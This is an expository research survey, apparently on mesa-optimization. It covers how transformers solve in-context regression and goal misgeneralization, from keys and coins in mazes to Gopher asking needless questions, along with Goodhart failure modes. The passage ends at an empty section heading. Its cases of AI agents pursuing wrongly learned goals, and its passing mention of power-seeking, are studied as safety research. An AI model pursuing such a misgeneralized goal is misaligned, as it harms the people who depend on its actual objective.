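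Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a network that outputs 40 is an optimizer. If one thinks it uses a fixed formula and the other thinks it differentiates the profit function, they disagree about how the network works. They could test this by adding a cubic cost, or by overwriting one of the network's intermediate results and seeing whether it recovers.

Two people may agree that the network differentiates the profit function and solves for 40 in a single pass, but still disagree about the word "optimizer". One may call it an optimizer because it gets 10 bits, while the other says it isn't one because it fails Flint's test. Both results are correct, and no further experiment on the network would settle which of them should decide the name. Whether direct optimization has to include search is also a question about what to call things.

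The intentional stance involves both kinds of disagreement. How well the goal of profit predicts the network's outputs is a fact about the network, but whether the goal is worth ascribing depends on what else the researchers can use to predict those outputs. Flint's account also lets them choose whether to draw the system's boundary around the network alone or include the factory. They can then observe whether production returns to 40 after a breakdown.

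## What trained networks compute when an exact solution exists

Most of the evidence on what trained networks compute when an exact solution exists comes from linear regression, the problem of fitting a weighted sum to examples. The best fit has an exact formula, and transformers can learn to solve the problem from examples in a prompt, so researchers can compare the transformers with several textbook methods. The networks they have studied behave mostly like iterative solvers. None of these studies found a network that takes an objective as input, differentiates it and solves the resulting equation.

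### A prompt with an exact answer

Suppose a prompt pairs the input 1 with the answer 3 and the input 2 with the answer 6, then gives the input 4 without an answer. A good predictor outputs 12. A trained transformer can do this without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. In the experiments, every prompt follows a new hidden rule, so memorized answers don't help.

With several inputs per example, the rule is a list of weights *w*, one for each input. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus *λ* times the sum of the squared weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

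*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where each row of *X* holds the inputs of one example, *y* lists the answers and *I* is the identity matrix. If *λ* is zero, the method is called ordinary least squares.

With one input per example, the formula multiplies each input by its answer, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus *λ*. The prompt above gives 15/(5 + *λ*), which is 3 for least squares and 2.5 if *λ* is 1. The penalty makes the fit worse here because the answers are exact, but it helps when they contain random errors. If the errors and the hidden weights are both Gaussian with mean zero, the best *λ* is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ridge regression in this case as the exact average over the possible rules, and gradient descent as an approximation to it for a system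 with limited computation.

The table shows what four methods predict for the input 4 after two different pairs of examples. The gradient step starts from a weight of zero and uses half the squared error as the loss, with a step size of 0.1.

| Method | After 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 | After 1 → 3 and 3 → 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 12 | 12 |
| Ridge regression, *λ* = 1 | 10 | 10.9 |
| One gradient step | 6 | 12 |
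| Copying the answer to the nearest input | 6 | 9 |

The gradient step agrees with copying on the first prompt and with least squares on the second. A researcher therefore has to compare these methods on many prompts to tell them apart.

### Comparing predictions

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of a 16-layer transformer with those of least squares, a single gradient step, and copying from the nearest examples. The prompts had up to 40 examples, each with eight inputs. The transformer's predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples, and much further from those of the other two methods.

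Prompts with fewer than eight examples were especially informative because many rules fit them perfectly. Suppose a prompt's only example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and the answer is 2. Weights of 1 and 1 fit it, as do 2 and 0. Least squares conventionally chooses the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is 1 and 1. The transformer's predictions matched this convention. When the answers contained random errors, the predictions were closest to ridge regression with the theoretically best *λ*.

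Smaller networks behaved differently. A one-layer network best matched a single gradient step, though not closely. Networks with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can take one gradient step, or update an exact ridge solution to include one new example. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) extended this to computing the complete ridge solution to any desired precision. For least squares, the number of layers its construction needs grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training might never find them.

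Even perfect agreement between a network and a formula doesn't show that the network uses the formula. Akyürek and colleagues point out that their comparison measures agreement between outputs, regardless of the algorithm that produced them. Someone could find the weight of 3 by elimination, by updating an exact solution one example at a time, or by running gradient descent for long enough. All three methods predict 12, and they would agree on every other prompt too. Comparing predictions can rule out only methods that give different answers.

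Similar error rates are even weaker evidence that two systems use the same algorithm. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same kind of task. Its average error roughly matched that of a Newton-type method stopped after five iterations. But the LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, while the Newton-type method was equally accurate on both. The LSTM behaved more like a form of gradient descent that updates its weights after each example and gradually loses what it learned from the first ones.

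### Following the answer through the layers

A transformer's layers operate one after another, so researchers can also examine how an answer develops. Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs per example. They then froze it and fitted a new output stage to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. The predictions improved from layer to layer, as they would in an iterative solver.

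The researchers compared this progress with that of gradient descent and iterative Newton. Ordinary Newton's method needs only one step here, as with the seller's profit, but with many weights that step requires inverting a matrix. Iterative Newton finds the inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. To invert a number *s*, it repeatedly replaces its estimate *m* with 2*m* − *sm*².

In the first prompt, *s* is 5. Starting from 0.1, Newton's method estimates its inverse as 0.15, 0.1875 and then about 0.199. Multiplying all four values by 15 gives weights of 1.5, 2.25, 2.81 and 2.99, which miss the correct weight of 3 by a half, a quarter, a sixteenth and a 256th of its value. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 halves the error at each step, so starting from zero it takes 8 steps to get within a 256th and 16 to match the next Newton iteration.

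From the third layer to the ninth, each layer of the transformer made about as much progress as three iterations of this Newton method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially over these layers, and some individual layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder by giving the inputs 100 times as much variance in some directions as in others. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge on this version, far too many for 12 layers to carry out one by one. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before.

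This is good evidence against ordinary gradient descent in these networks, but it doesn't identify the algorithm they use. BFGS, another method that uses curvature, showed a similar pattern, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some such method. They also mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton. They prove that a transformer can run iterative Newton at one iteration per layer, plus eight layers for setting up and reading out the answer. Since the trained layers seemed to advance by three iterations each, the trained network can't be a copy of the one in the proof.

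Iterative Newton is also hard to place among the five procedures. Like other iterative solvers, it refines an estimate step by step, but the estimate is of the inverse in the exact formula. A missile's computer might similarly refine the square root in its formula for a heading. Iterative Newton never has to calculate how well a trial set of weights fits the examples.

### Looking for intermediate results

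Researchers can also tell the candidate methods apart by looking for a quantity that one method has to calculate and another doesn't. They often use a probe, a small model trained to recover that quantity from the network's internal values.

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for *X*ᵀ*y*, the sums of inputs multiplied by answers, and for the least-squares weights. In problems with four inputs, the sums became recoverable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12, which is the order in which a solver would calculate them. As a check, they also probed a network trained on prompts that all had the same hidden weights, so it did not need to infer them from each prompt. The probes recovered the sums much less well from that network.

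These results suggest that the network computes *X*ᵀ*y*. Gradient descent and the exact formula both use this quantity, so finding it doesn't favour either. A better test would look for a quantity that involves the inverse matrix, which plain gradient descent never calculates.

Probes also show only that a quantity can be recovered from the network, not that the network uses it. The quantities in this experiment were recoverable mainly with a nonlinear probe, which is flexible enough to do some of the calculation itself. A stronger test would be to overwrite the suspected quantity and check whether the prediction changes as expected.

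### Gradient steps in the parameters

Researchers can sometimes read a one-layer network's algorithm from its parameters. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* gives parameters that make a single layer of linear attention, a simplified transformer layer, carry out one gradient step on a regression problem. The paper reports that training produced either very similar behaviour or the same parameters, and concludes that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers.

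The regression experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. Each item was a list of numbers. In the simplest task, a matrix turned each item into the next one, with some noise added, and every sequence had a new random matrix. To predict well, a network had to estimate the matrix from the items it had already seen. The researchers hypothesized that it did this by fitting a linear model internally, with the squared error on those items as its mesa-objective.

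After training, a single layer of linear attention took almost exactly one gradient step on this objective. Both its parameters and its error rate matched the theory. In a six-layer version, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention unit with a 16-parameter expression, with almost no loss of accuracy. But even this expression was hard to interpret, so they used probes.

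In their theory of deeper networks, most layers approximate the inverse in the ridge formula multiplied by the current item, and a single gradient step then gives the answer. Layers can do this by adding up a series. For example, the inverse of 0.5 is 2, and the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … gets steadily closer to 2 without any division. As the theory predicts, a probe for the inverse multiplied by the current item worked better in later layers and with longer sequences, and so did a probe for the next item. The first probe gives more specific evidence than finding *X*ᵀ*y*, because it concerns the inverse.

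The theory also predicted how accurate standard transformers would be. As sequences got longer, networks with three and seven attention layers improved almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did, respectively. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to match the networks.

A rival explanation was that the networks found similar items earlier in the sequence and copied what came after them. In the researchers' comparison, this method became much less accurate as the number of values in each item grew, while least squares was hardly affected. The first layer of the standard transformers did some copying, but this paired neighbouring items so that later layers could treat them as inputs and answers.

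This pairing caused errors when von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, which the networks had never trained on. The predictions improved with more examples, but the first layer paired every item with the next one. In the sequence 1, 3, 2, 6, it would treat 3 as the answer to 1 and 6 as the answer to 2, but also 2 as the answer to 3. The best fit to all three pairs has a weight of 1.5 instead of the correct 3. Adding a specially trained separator between examples made the predictions much better.

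### A layer that solves the problem exactly

If a transformer needs many layers to approximate least squares, a layer that computes the exact solution should be able to replace several of them. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer, called the mesa-layer. For each new item, it solves a ridge regression problem on everything it has received so far.

Starting again each time would require a new matrix inversion for every item. The mesa-layer instead stores the current inverse, *R*, and updates it. If the new input is *k*, the updated inverse is

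*R* − *Rkk*ᵀ*R* / (1 + *k*ᵀ*Rk*).

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula, and the method is called recursive least squares. In the first prompt, with a ridge penalty of 1, *R* starts at 1. The input 1 changes it to 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the input 2 then changes it to 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The layer also keeps a running sum of each input times its answer, which is 3 after the first example and 15 after the second. Multiplying each sum by the current *R* gives weights of 1.5 and 2.5.

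The values 1.5 and 2.5 are the exact ridge solutions for one example and for two. Although the calculation goes through the examples one by one, 1.5 is the correct answer to a problem with less data, not a rough guess at 2.5. The mesa-layer therefore evaluates a fixed formula, even though it does so recursively.

The mesa-layer performed much better than a single layer of linear attention, and six layers of linear attention nearly matched it. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer also did better than the other models, including standard transformers with seven attention layers, on all three kinds of sequence in the study. The other two kinds were sequences in which the network received only part of each item, and sequences with a nonlinear rule. The mesa-layer's main disadvantage is that it has to process items in order, which makes it harder to train efficiently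 on current hardware.

This success supports the theory that ordinary transformers approximate least squares, but the mesa-layer itself is a poor example of learned optimization. Its designers chose the squared-error objective and wrote the solution into the layer. Training determines only which inputs and targets the layer fits and how strong the penalty is.

The mesa-layer's exact solution can also be very close to a gradient step. With a very large penalty, *R* barely changes as examples arrive, so the weights are almost a constant multiple of the running sum. A single gradient step from zero gives a constant multiple of the same sum. With a penalty of 1,000, the exact ridge weight in the first prompt is 15/1,005, or about 0.0149. A gradient step with a step size of 0.001 gives 0.015, so nobody could tell from these two outputs which system had solved an equation.

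### When training leads to a gradient step

The experiments don't show whether training must produce a gradient step or merely did so in these cases. Zheng, Huang and colleagues answered this question in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) for a very simple case, a single layer of linear attention that predicts the next item in a sequence. Multiplying each number in an item by its own hidden multiplier gives the corresponding number in the next item. The multipliers are complex numbers with an absolute value of 1, so the absolute value of each number stays the same from one item to the next.

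Their theorem requires certain averages of products of the numbers in each sequence's first item to be zero, and certain averages of their higher powers to be finite. Independent numbers with a mean of zero and finite higher moments, such as Gaussian ones, meet this condition. If the layer's parameters also start in a suitable diagonal form, training by gradient descent with infinitely small steps makes the layer converge to an algorithm that estimates the multipliers with one gradient step from zero on a least-squares problem. The layer then applies these multipliers to the latest item.

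A layer can implement this algorithm and still predict badly. If the first item is Gaussian and the sequences are long, the layer's predictions are on average a fifth of the correct value, because it uses the same step size for every sequence. With the step size that training finds, the layer multiplies the correct value of each number by *x*²/(5*σ*²), where *x* is the number's starting value and *σ* is the standard deviation. The prediction is therefore a fifth of the correct value when the starting value is one standard deviation from zero, and correct only when it is about 2.24 standard deviations from zero. Large numbers contribute most to the squared error, so training finds a step size that works for them but is too small for the rest.

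An exact solver would divide by *x*² and get every case right. A single gradient step can do equally well only if *x*² never varies, for example when each sequence starts with one number of a fixed size and zeros everywhere else. Zheng and colleagues prove that the step succeeds in that case.

They also examined a case that violates the condition, in which every sequence starts from a list of ones. Training still led to one gradient step if they held the off-diagonal parameters fixed, but they prove that it doesn't without this restriction. In their simulations of the unrestricted case, the layer appeared to use preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the step differently in different directions. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* had already proved that a step of this kind is optimal for a single layer of linear attention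 on ordinary regression problems.

So even one layer can learn different algorithms from different data. *From Approximation to Emergence* draws the same conclusion about in-context learning in general. It adds that researchers are asking whether transformers also find the appropriate classical procedures for other problems, such as fitting decision trees.

### The dispute over calling these networks mesa-optimizers

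The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, about the original gradient-descent paper, led to an argument over whether these networks are mesa-optimizers. One reader thought they fit the 2019 definition because they use an optimization algorithm, gradient descent, to reduce a particular objective, the squared error.

Another reader replied that the definition then leaves out most of what makes mesa-optimizers dangerous. A program that finds a square root by minimizing (*x*² − 2)² is harmless no matter how well it works. The usual worries, such as a system seeking power because power helps with almost any goal, apply to objectives that depend on what a system's outputs do in the world. The first reader objected that if only power-seeking systems counted as optimizers, ordinary gradient descent on a network's parameters wouldn't count. The other reader accepted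 that both were optimizers, but said that most functions are safe to optimize.

By the end, the two readers hardly disagreed about the networks. Fitting a line to the examples in a prompt can count as mesa-optimization without giving a network any reason to seek power. A third reader thought the result was still relevant to the risks because it weakened the argument that mesa-optimizers won't arise because an internal optimization algorithm would be too inefficient for training to favour. That seems right, although small networks trained only on regression are weak evidence about networks trained on many tasks.

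In the discussion of the post, the commenter nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the networks don't represent an objective. A program that can differentiate any function it receives is very different from one that computes a particular function that happens to be the derivative of something, and the networks are of the second kind. If a system can't adapt to a new objective, nostalgebraist argued, calling it an optimizer is "vacuous", because a trivial objective like the bottle cap's fits any program.

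For example, suppose a prompt gives the input 1 three times, with the answers 3, 3 and 9. The weight with the smallest squared error is 5, the average of the answers. Minimizing the absolute error instead would give a weight of 3, the middle answer. A layer that uses only the sum of the products of inputs and answers, which is 15, can't compute the middle answer, because the answers 5, 5 and 5 would give the same sum but have a different middle answer.

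The objection is strongest for a single gradient step from zero, but a deeper network could contain more of the objective. In the prompt that pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, the squared error of a weight *w* is 5*w*² − 30*w* + 45. The sum of the squared inputs, 5, and the sum of each input times its output, 15, determine this function except for the constant. A single step from zero uses only the 15. A deeper network that calculates both sums and uses them to find the best weight has as much information about the objective as a solver that starts from the derivative. But it would have only the numbers that vary between prompts. The rule that errors are squared would be fixed in its parameters, as the shape of the profit function is fixed in (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*).

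### General language models

The networks in these experiments were small and trained only on regression or artificial sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues call theirs a "toy model" of mesa-optimization and say that researchers still need to study it outside controlled settings. Language models learn from text and have to use the same layers for many other tasks.

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) argues that large language models can do regression well when a prompt contains examples, but notes that researchers still disagree about whether they use gradient descent to do it. Fu and colleagues report that one group found that language models learning from a prompt behave much like models fine-tuned by gradient descent, while another argued that real language models don't work this way.

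Part of the scepticism concerns how the experiments present their data. The forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* points out that the original paper put each input and its answer into a single token, the unit of data a transformer receives, whereas a language model reads the input first and then has to predict the answer. The post acknowledges that the paper also tested separate tokens, and that this made little difference to its argument.

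*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues more broadly against expecting clean algorithms inside language models. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who cannot examine many continuations and relies on habits formed by years of slower analysis. Like Vendrov, the post argues that repeating one procedure would use up a network's limited computation. It therefore predicts that networks will mostly use a complicated mixture of heuristics, some of which resemble parts of an optimization algorithm.

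One of the post's predictions is that a network trained on knapsack problems won't rediscover dynamic programming, a standard method for solving them exactly. In a knapsack problem, someone has to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms, and the items weigh 6, 5 and 5 kilograms and are worth 66, 50 and 50 dollars. A simple heuristic takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. This is the 6-kilogram item, which leaves no room for either of the others, so the bag is worth 66 dollars. The other two items together are worth 100 dollars. Dynamic programming finds this better choice by first working out the best value for every smaller bag.

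One commenter disagreed and expected a network to find the exact method if it had more layers than the largest weight in the problem. Another cited the regression studies as evidence that transformers can learn something close to a general learning algorithm. The post's author thought those papers offered an initial hypothesis rather than a finding, but said a network using dynamic programming would change their mind considerably.

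The later regression results suggest that trained transformers repeat similar steps over several layers, which counts against the strongest version of the prediction. But regression is unusually favourable to such repetition, because the networks had only one kind of problem to solve and the steps consist mostly of multiplications and additions that attention layers already perform. The knapsack prediction also has little bearing on analytic solving, because the choices in a knapsack problem are whole items, so there is no derivative to set to zero.

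None of these studies identifies a first-order-condition solver inside a general language model. When a language model writes out its working, it may differentiate a profit function and solve for the best quantity, and anyone can check the steps. Those steps don't show whether a network ever does the same thing internally when it outputs only a number.

Researchers could help answer this by giving a model the seller's problem with unusual costs, such as the cubic one, and asking for the best quantity without allowing any written steps. Correct answers for many unfamiliar cost functions would rule out the fixed formula, but the model could still have scored several quantities or improved a guess. The researchers would then have to look for the derivative's coefficients in the layers before the answer appeared, and edit them to check whether the model used them.

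## Whether a formula can carry a wrongly learned goal

A system can learn the wrong goal without searching. Suppose developers train a model to choose the single seller's quantity and reward it for profit, but every market in the training data has a unit cost *c* of zero, as a market for downloads might. Profit then equals revenue, and the best quantity is *a*/(2*b*). A model that learns this formula gets a perfect score, and so does one that learns the full profit formula, (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*).

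The two formulas give different answers once units cost something to make. The table shows what happens when *a* is 100 and *b* is 1.

| Unit cost | Revenue formula's quantity | Its profit | Best quantity | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,500 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 50 | −500 | 20 | 400 |

The revenue formula still finds the quantity that maximizes revenue. If *a* rises to 240 and *b* to 2, for example, it gives 60 units. Its competence carries over to new markets, but its goal is no longer the one the developers rewarded. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The developers rewarded profit and measured it correctly in every training market, so the problem isn't a badly chosen reward.

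Many other formulas would also have passed. Suppose the model computes (*a* − *wc*)/(2*b*), where *w* is the weight it gives to cost. A weight of 1 gives the profit formula and a weight of 0 gives the revenue formula. While *c* is always zero, *w* has no effect on the score, so gradient descent on the score doesn't change it. If *w* started at −1, the model would make 80 units when *c* is 60 and lose 3,200.

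Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that far more predictors fit a finite set of training data than perform best in the world at large. They add that deep learning tends to favour simple solutions, which encourages it to rely on shortcuts. In the seller's case, this tendency would favour the revenue formula, which is simpler because it leaves out cost.

### A wrong goal or a wrong belief

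A revenue maximizer makes *a*/(2*b*) units in every market, exactly as a profit maximizer would if it believed every unit cost nothing. Someone could therefore object that the model has the right goal and a false belief about costs.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a way to separate capabilities from goals. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. But unit cost belongs to both, because it is a fact about the factory and a term in the reward.

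They also compare goal misgeneralization to the problem of inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. Some candidate reward functions would lead to different choices in a situation the observer hasn't seen yet, as revenue and profit do in any market with a positive cost. Others, such as a reward and the same reward doubled, always lead to the same choices. The dispute about goals and beliefs resembles this second case, because a profit maximizer with the false belief would choose the same quantity as a revenue maximizer in every market.

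For a fixed formula, no fact seems able to settle whether the model has the wrong goal or a false belief about the cost. The expression *a*/(2*b*) contains neither a profit function nor an estimate of the cost. A false belief becomes less plausible if the cost is one of the model's inputs, because the model would have to receive the number 60 and still believe the cost is zero. Even then, it might never have learned what that input means. An example from the discussion of Manheim's posts on optimization has the same ambiguity. One system controls a room's temperature using a thermometer on the wall, and another uses a thermometer on the floor. They may have the same goal and measure it differently, or "temperature" may mean something different to each.

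Derive-and-solve gives researchers more to examine. If they found the function 100*q* − *q*², with no term for cost, they would have good reason to say the solver had the wrong goal. If they found 100*q* − *q*² − *cq*, with *c* stuck at zero, the error would look like a false belief, because the profit function would be there and setting *c* to 60 would move the answer from 50 to 20.

Researchers might instead find 100*q* − *q*² − *wcq*, with the correct cost *c* and a weight *w* of zero. The zero could mean that the solver's objective leaves out cost, or that its model of the world has someone else paying the bill. The algebra is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers would need to know how the rest of the system uses the numbers, for example whether it counts the cost when a user asks how much money the firm will have left.

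### Experiments with keys, coins and cheese

Barnett's argument that the term "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow relied partly on an imagined agent in a maze of keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. If keys are scarce in training, heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards. Barnett thought a simple feedforward network, which passes information once from input to output, could do this by following a wall until a key came into view. The network would select among options only at the last step, when it picks the move with the highest output. He called this a heuristic and didn't think it made the network an optimizer.

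Langosco and colleagues built the maze, trained feedforward networks on levels with twice as many chests as keys, and tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

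In another of their experiments, the agent had to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ignored the coin and went to the end. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze also went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

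CoinRun also shows why an objective found inside a system can be misleading. The system had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. Anyone who had taken the critic's objective for the agent's goal would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

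The agents in these experiments may still have searched. Even a feedforward network could do a small search by scoring several options in parallel in one pass. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, but that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues collected examples from a wider range of systems. In one, Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, had to ask the user for the values of unknowns and then evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. All ten examples in the prompt had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three, but when an expression had none, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. It had apparently learned from the prompt to always ask something first.

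Among the examples, search is least plausible in image classifiers. One classifier was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues say that we can interpret this as a goal of detecting rulers, but many people would call it a mistake. The revenue formula is a clearer case than either the agents or the classifiers, because it certainly does no searching and it competently maximizes something that firms sometimes do pursue. But it is limited as evidence because nobody has trained a network and found that it learned this formula.

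The experiments also do not show how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. In 2026, *Institutional AI* still treated the keys, coin and cheese experiments as part of the most direct evidence that systems can develop goals of their own.

### Training on the cases that differ

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer test games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The learned goal lay between collecting shields only when monsters were present and always collecting them, much as *w* could lie between 0 and 1. An agent trained on 100-step games had experience of playing after the monsters were gone, and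 didn't have this problem.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain when ordinary training can miss such a difference in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. For example, a market with zero costs is non-distinguishing for revenue and profit. They prove that a policy can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still come close to the highest possible average reward in training, as long as distinguishing levels are rare enough.

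For example, suppose 2 per cent of the training markets have a unit cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of zero, with *a* at 100 and *b* at 1. The profit formula yields an average profit of 2,482 and the revenue formula 2,480. A training process that stops when average profit is within a tenth of a per cent of the maximum could end with either formula.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead propose minimizing regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, on the levels where it is largest. An adversary looks for those levels, and the model trains on them. If the adversary can choose any unit cost up to 60, it will choose 60, where the revenue formula falls short by 900. To bring that shortfall below 1, training would have to move *w* to within about 0.03 of its correct value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum possible also comes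 close to the best possible result on any mixture of the available levels.

Neither theorem depends on how a policy works internally, so both apply to formulas as well as to searches. In the paper's small grid-world experiments, standard training led to goal misgeneralization. Current regret-based methods were more robust but sometimes failed too. The approach also requires levels that distinguish the two goals and have a correct reward. An adversary can't choose a market with a positive cost if the developers can't produce one.

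### The dispute over limiting the worry to search

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. They count a model as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents that goal internally. They treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, in which the model searches using an explicit objective. This reverses the usual order, which is to ask first whether a model is a mesa-optimizer and then whether its objective is wrong. It also leaves out mesa-optimizers whose objective is the intended one.

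Rohin Shah had argued for the wider view since 2019. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the sense of the 2019 paper, and he hoped researchers wouldn't specialize in systems that search explicitly. Like Barnett, he was concerned that tools for finding an explicit objective might fail on a dangerous model that has none.

Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", in which a system does something so bad in use that we would rather it had failed completely. A commenter asked him for a realistic example that didn't involve mesa-optimization. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued this point adequately, but provisionally answered that humans are dangerous and aren't mesa-optimizers, so a system needn't be one to be dangerous. The commenter disputed the claim that humans aren't mesa-optimizers, because people who plan a terrorist attack surely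 search through possible plans.

The revenue formula literally meets Barnett's definition. At a unit cost of 60 it loses 500, whereas a system that failed completely and produced nothing would lose nothing. But it doesn't meet the commenter's challenge to show something worth worrying about, because a firm that loses money on each unit will soon notice.

One of Hubinger's co-authors took a position between the two. He agreed that "mesa-optimization" is too specific, but he thought "malign generalization" isn't informative enough because it leaves out goals. He saw the central claim as being that a system's own goals can differ from the criterion used to select it, which could be true even if the system isn't an optimizer. This claim is easier to apply to derive-and-solve than to a fixed formula, which may have no goals of its own to compare with that criterion.

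### When conditions change after training

Manheim gives a different reason to worry about solvers that don't search. He describes a direct mesa-optimizer, such as a rocket's guidance system, as a direct optimization system whose parameters were chosen by an earlier selection process. He warns that it can't check whether those parameters need changing, so a change in conditions could have particularly bad effects. He expects the problem to be far worse for mesa-optimizers that control something in the world, because they may do irreversible damage.

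His warning draws on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A developer who tries a hundred formulas on noisy sales data and keeps the best will probably find that it does worse next year. Here the selection takes place in training, and the finished formula is only its result.

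Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization leads into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, perhaps because the learned relationship was only an approximation. Suppose the seller has an extra cost of *q*³/30. When *a* − *c* is 2, the formula is nearly right: it tells the seller to make 1 unit, and the best quantity is about 0.95. When *a* − *c* is 80, a seller following the formula makes 40 units and loses 533, while making 20 units would earn 933.

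Alternatively, the relationship may have been exact up to a boundary and different beyond it. This would happen if the first 30 units cost nothing and each further unit cost 60. In small markets, where *a* is at most 60 and *b* is 1, the revenue formula never sets production above 30 units, so it also maximizes profit. When *a* reaches 100, it sets production at 50 units, for a profit of 1,300, whereas stopping at 30 would have earned 2,100. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. The original example, in which the unit cost rises everywhere, is slightly different, because the quantity the formula sets doesn't cause the change.

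In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and forgets that windmills slow the wind. A seller of durable goods could make a similar mistake by forgetting that this year's buyers may not buy again next year. Manheim discusses the danger for direct mesa-optimizers under causal Goodhart, but the paper with Garrabrant mentions regime changes in connection with both extremal and causal effects.

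Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A supplier who discovers that the seller's orders don't depend on cost can raise the price without losing orders. At 600 per unit, the revenue formula would still give an order of 50 units, and the firm would lose 27,500.

Solving directly doesn't obviously make any of this worse. A program that enumerates quantities and ranks them by revenue also picks 50 at every cost, because it doesn't test whether revenue is the right basis for ranking them. Information about the results would help. A seller that tried different quantities in the real market and recorded the profit earned would move from 50 towards 20 when the unit cost rose to 60.

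An evaluation step can also help if it tests something the rest of the system has got wrong. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose their own targets and evaluate them with an estimator. Such an agent can reject a badly chosen target before pursuing it. A fixed formula has no evaluation step unless a designer adds one.

An agent can keep pursuing a wrongly learned goal even when it has the information to detect the error. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected more and more penalties. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it could in principle have worked out that something was wrong.

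Another proposed remedy is to keep every function that fits the training data and ask a human when the functions disagree. This would work well for the seller. Formulas with values of *w* from 0 to 1 all agree when the unit cost is zero, but at a cost of 60 their answers range from 20 to 50, which would show the developers that training had not determined *w*. In larger systems, there may be too many functions to keep, and the system may ask for help too often if all of them have to agree.

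### How much harm a wrong formula can do

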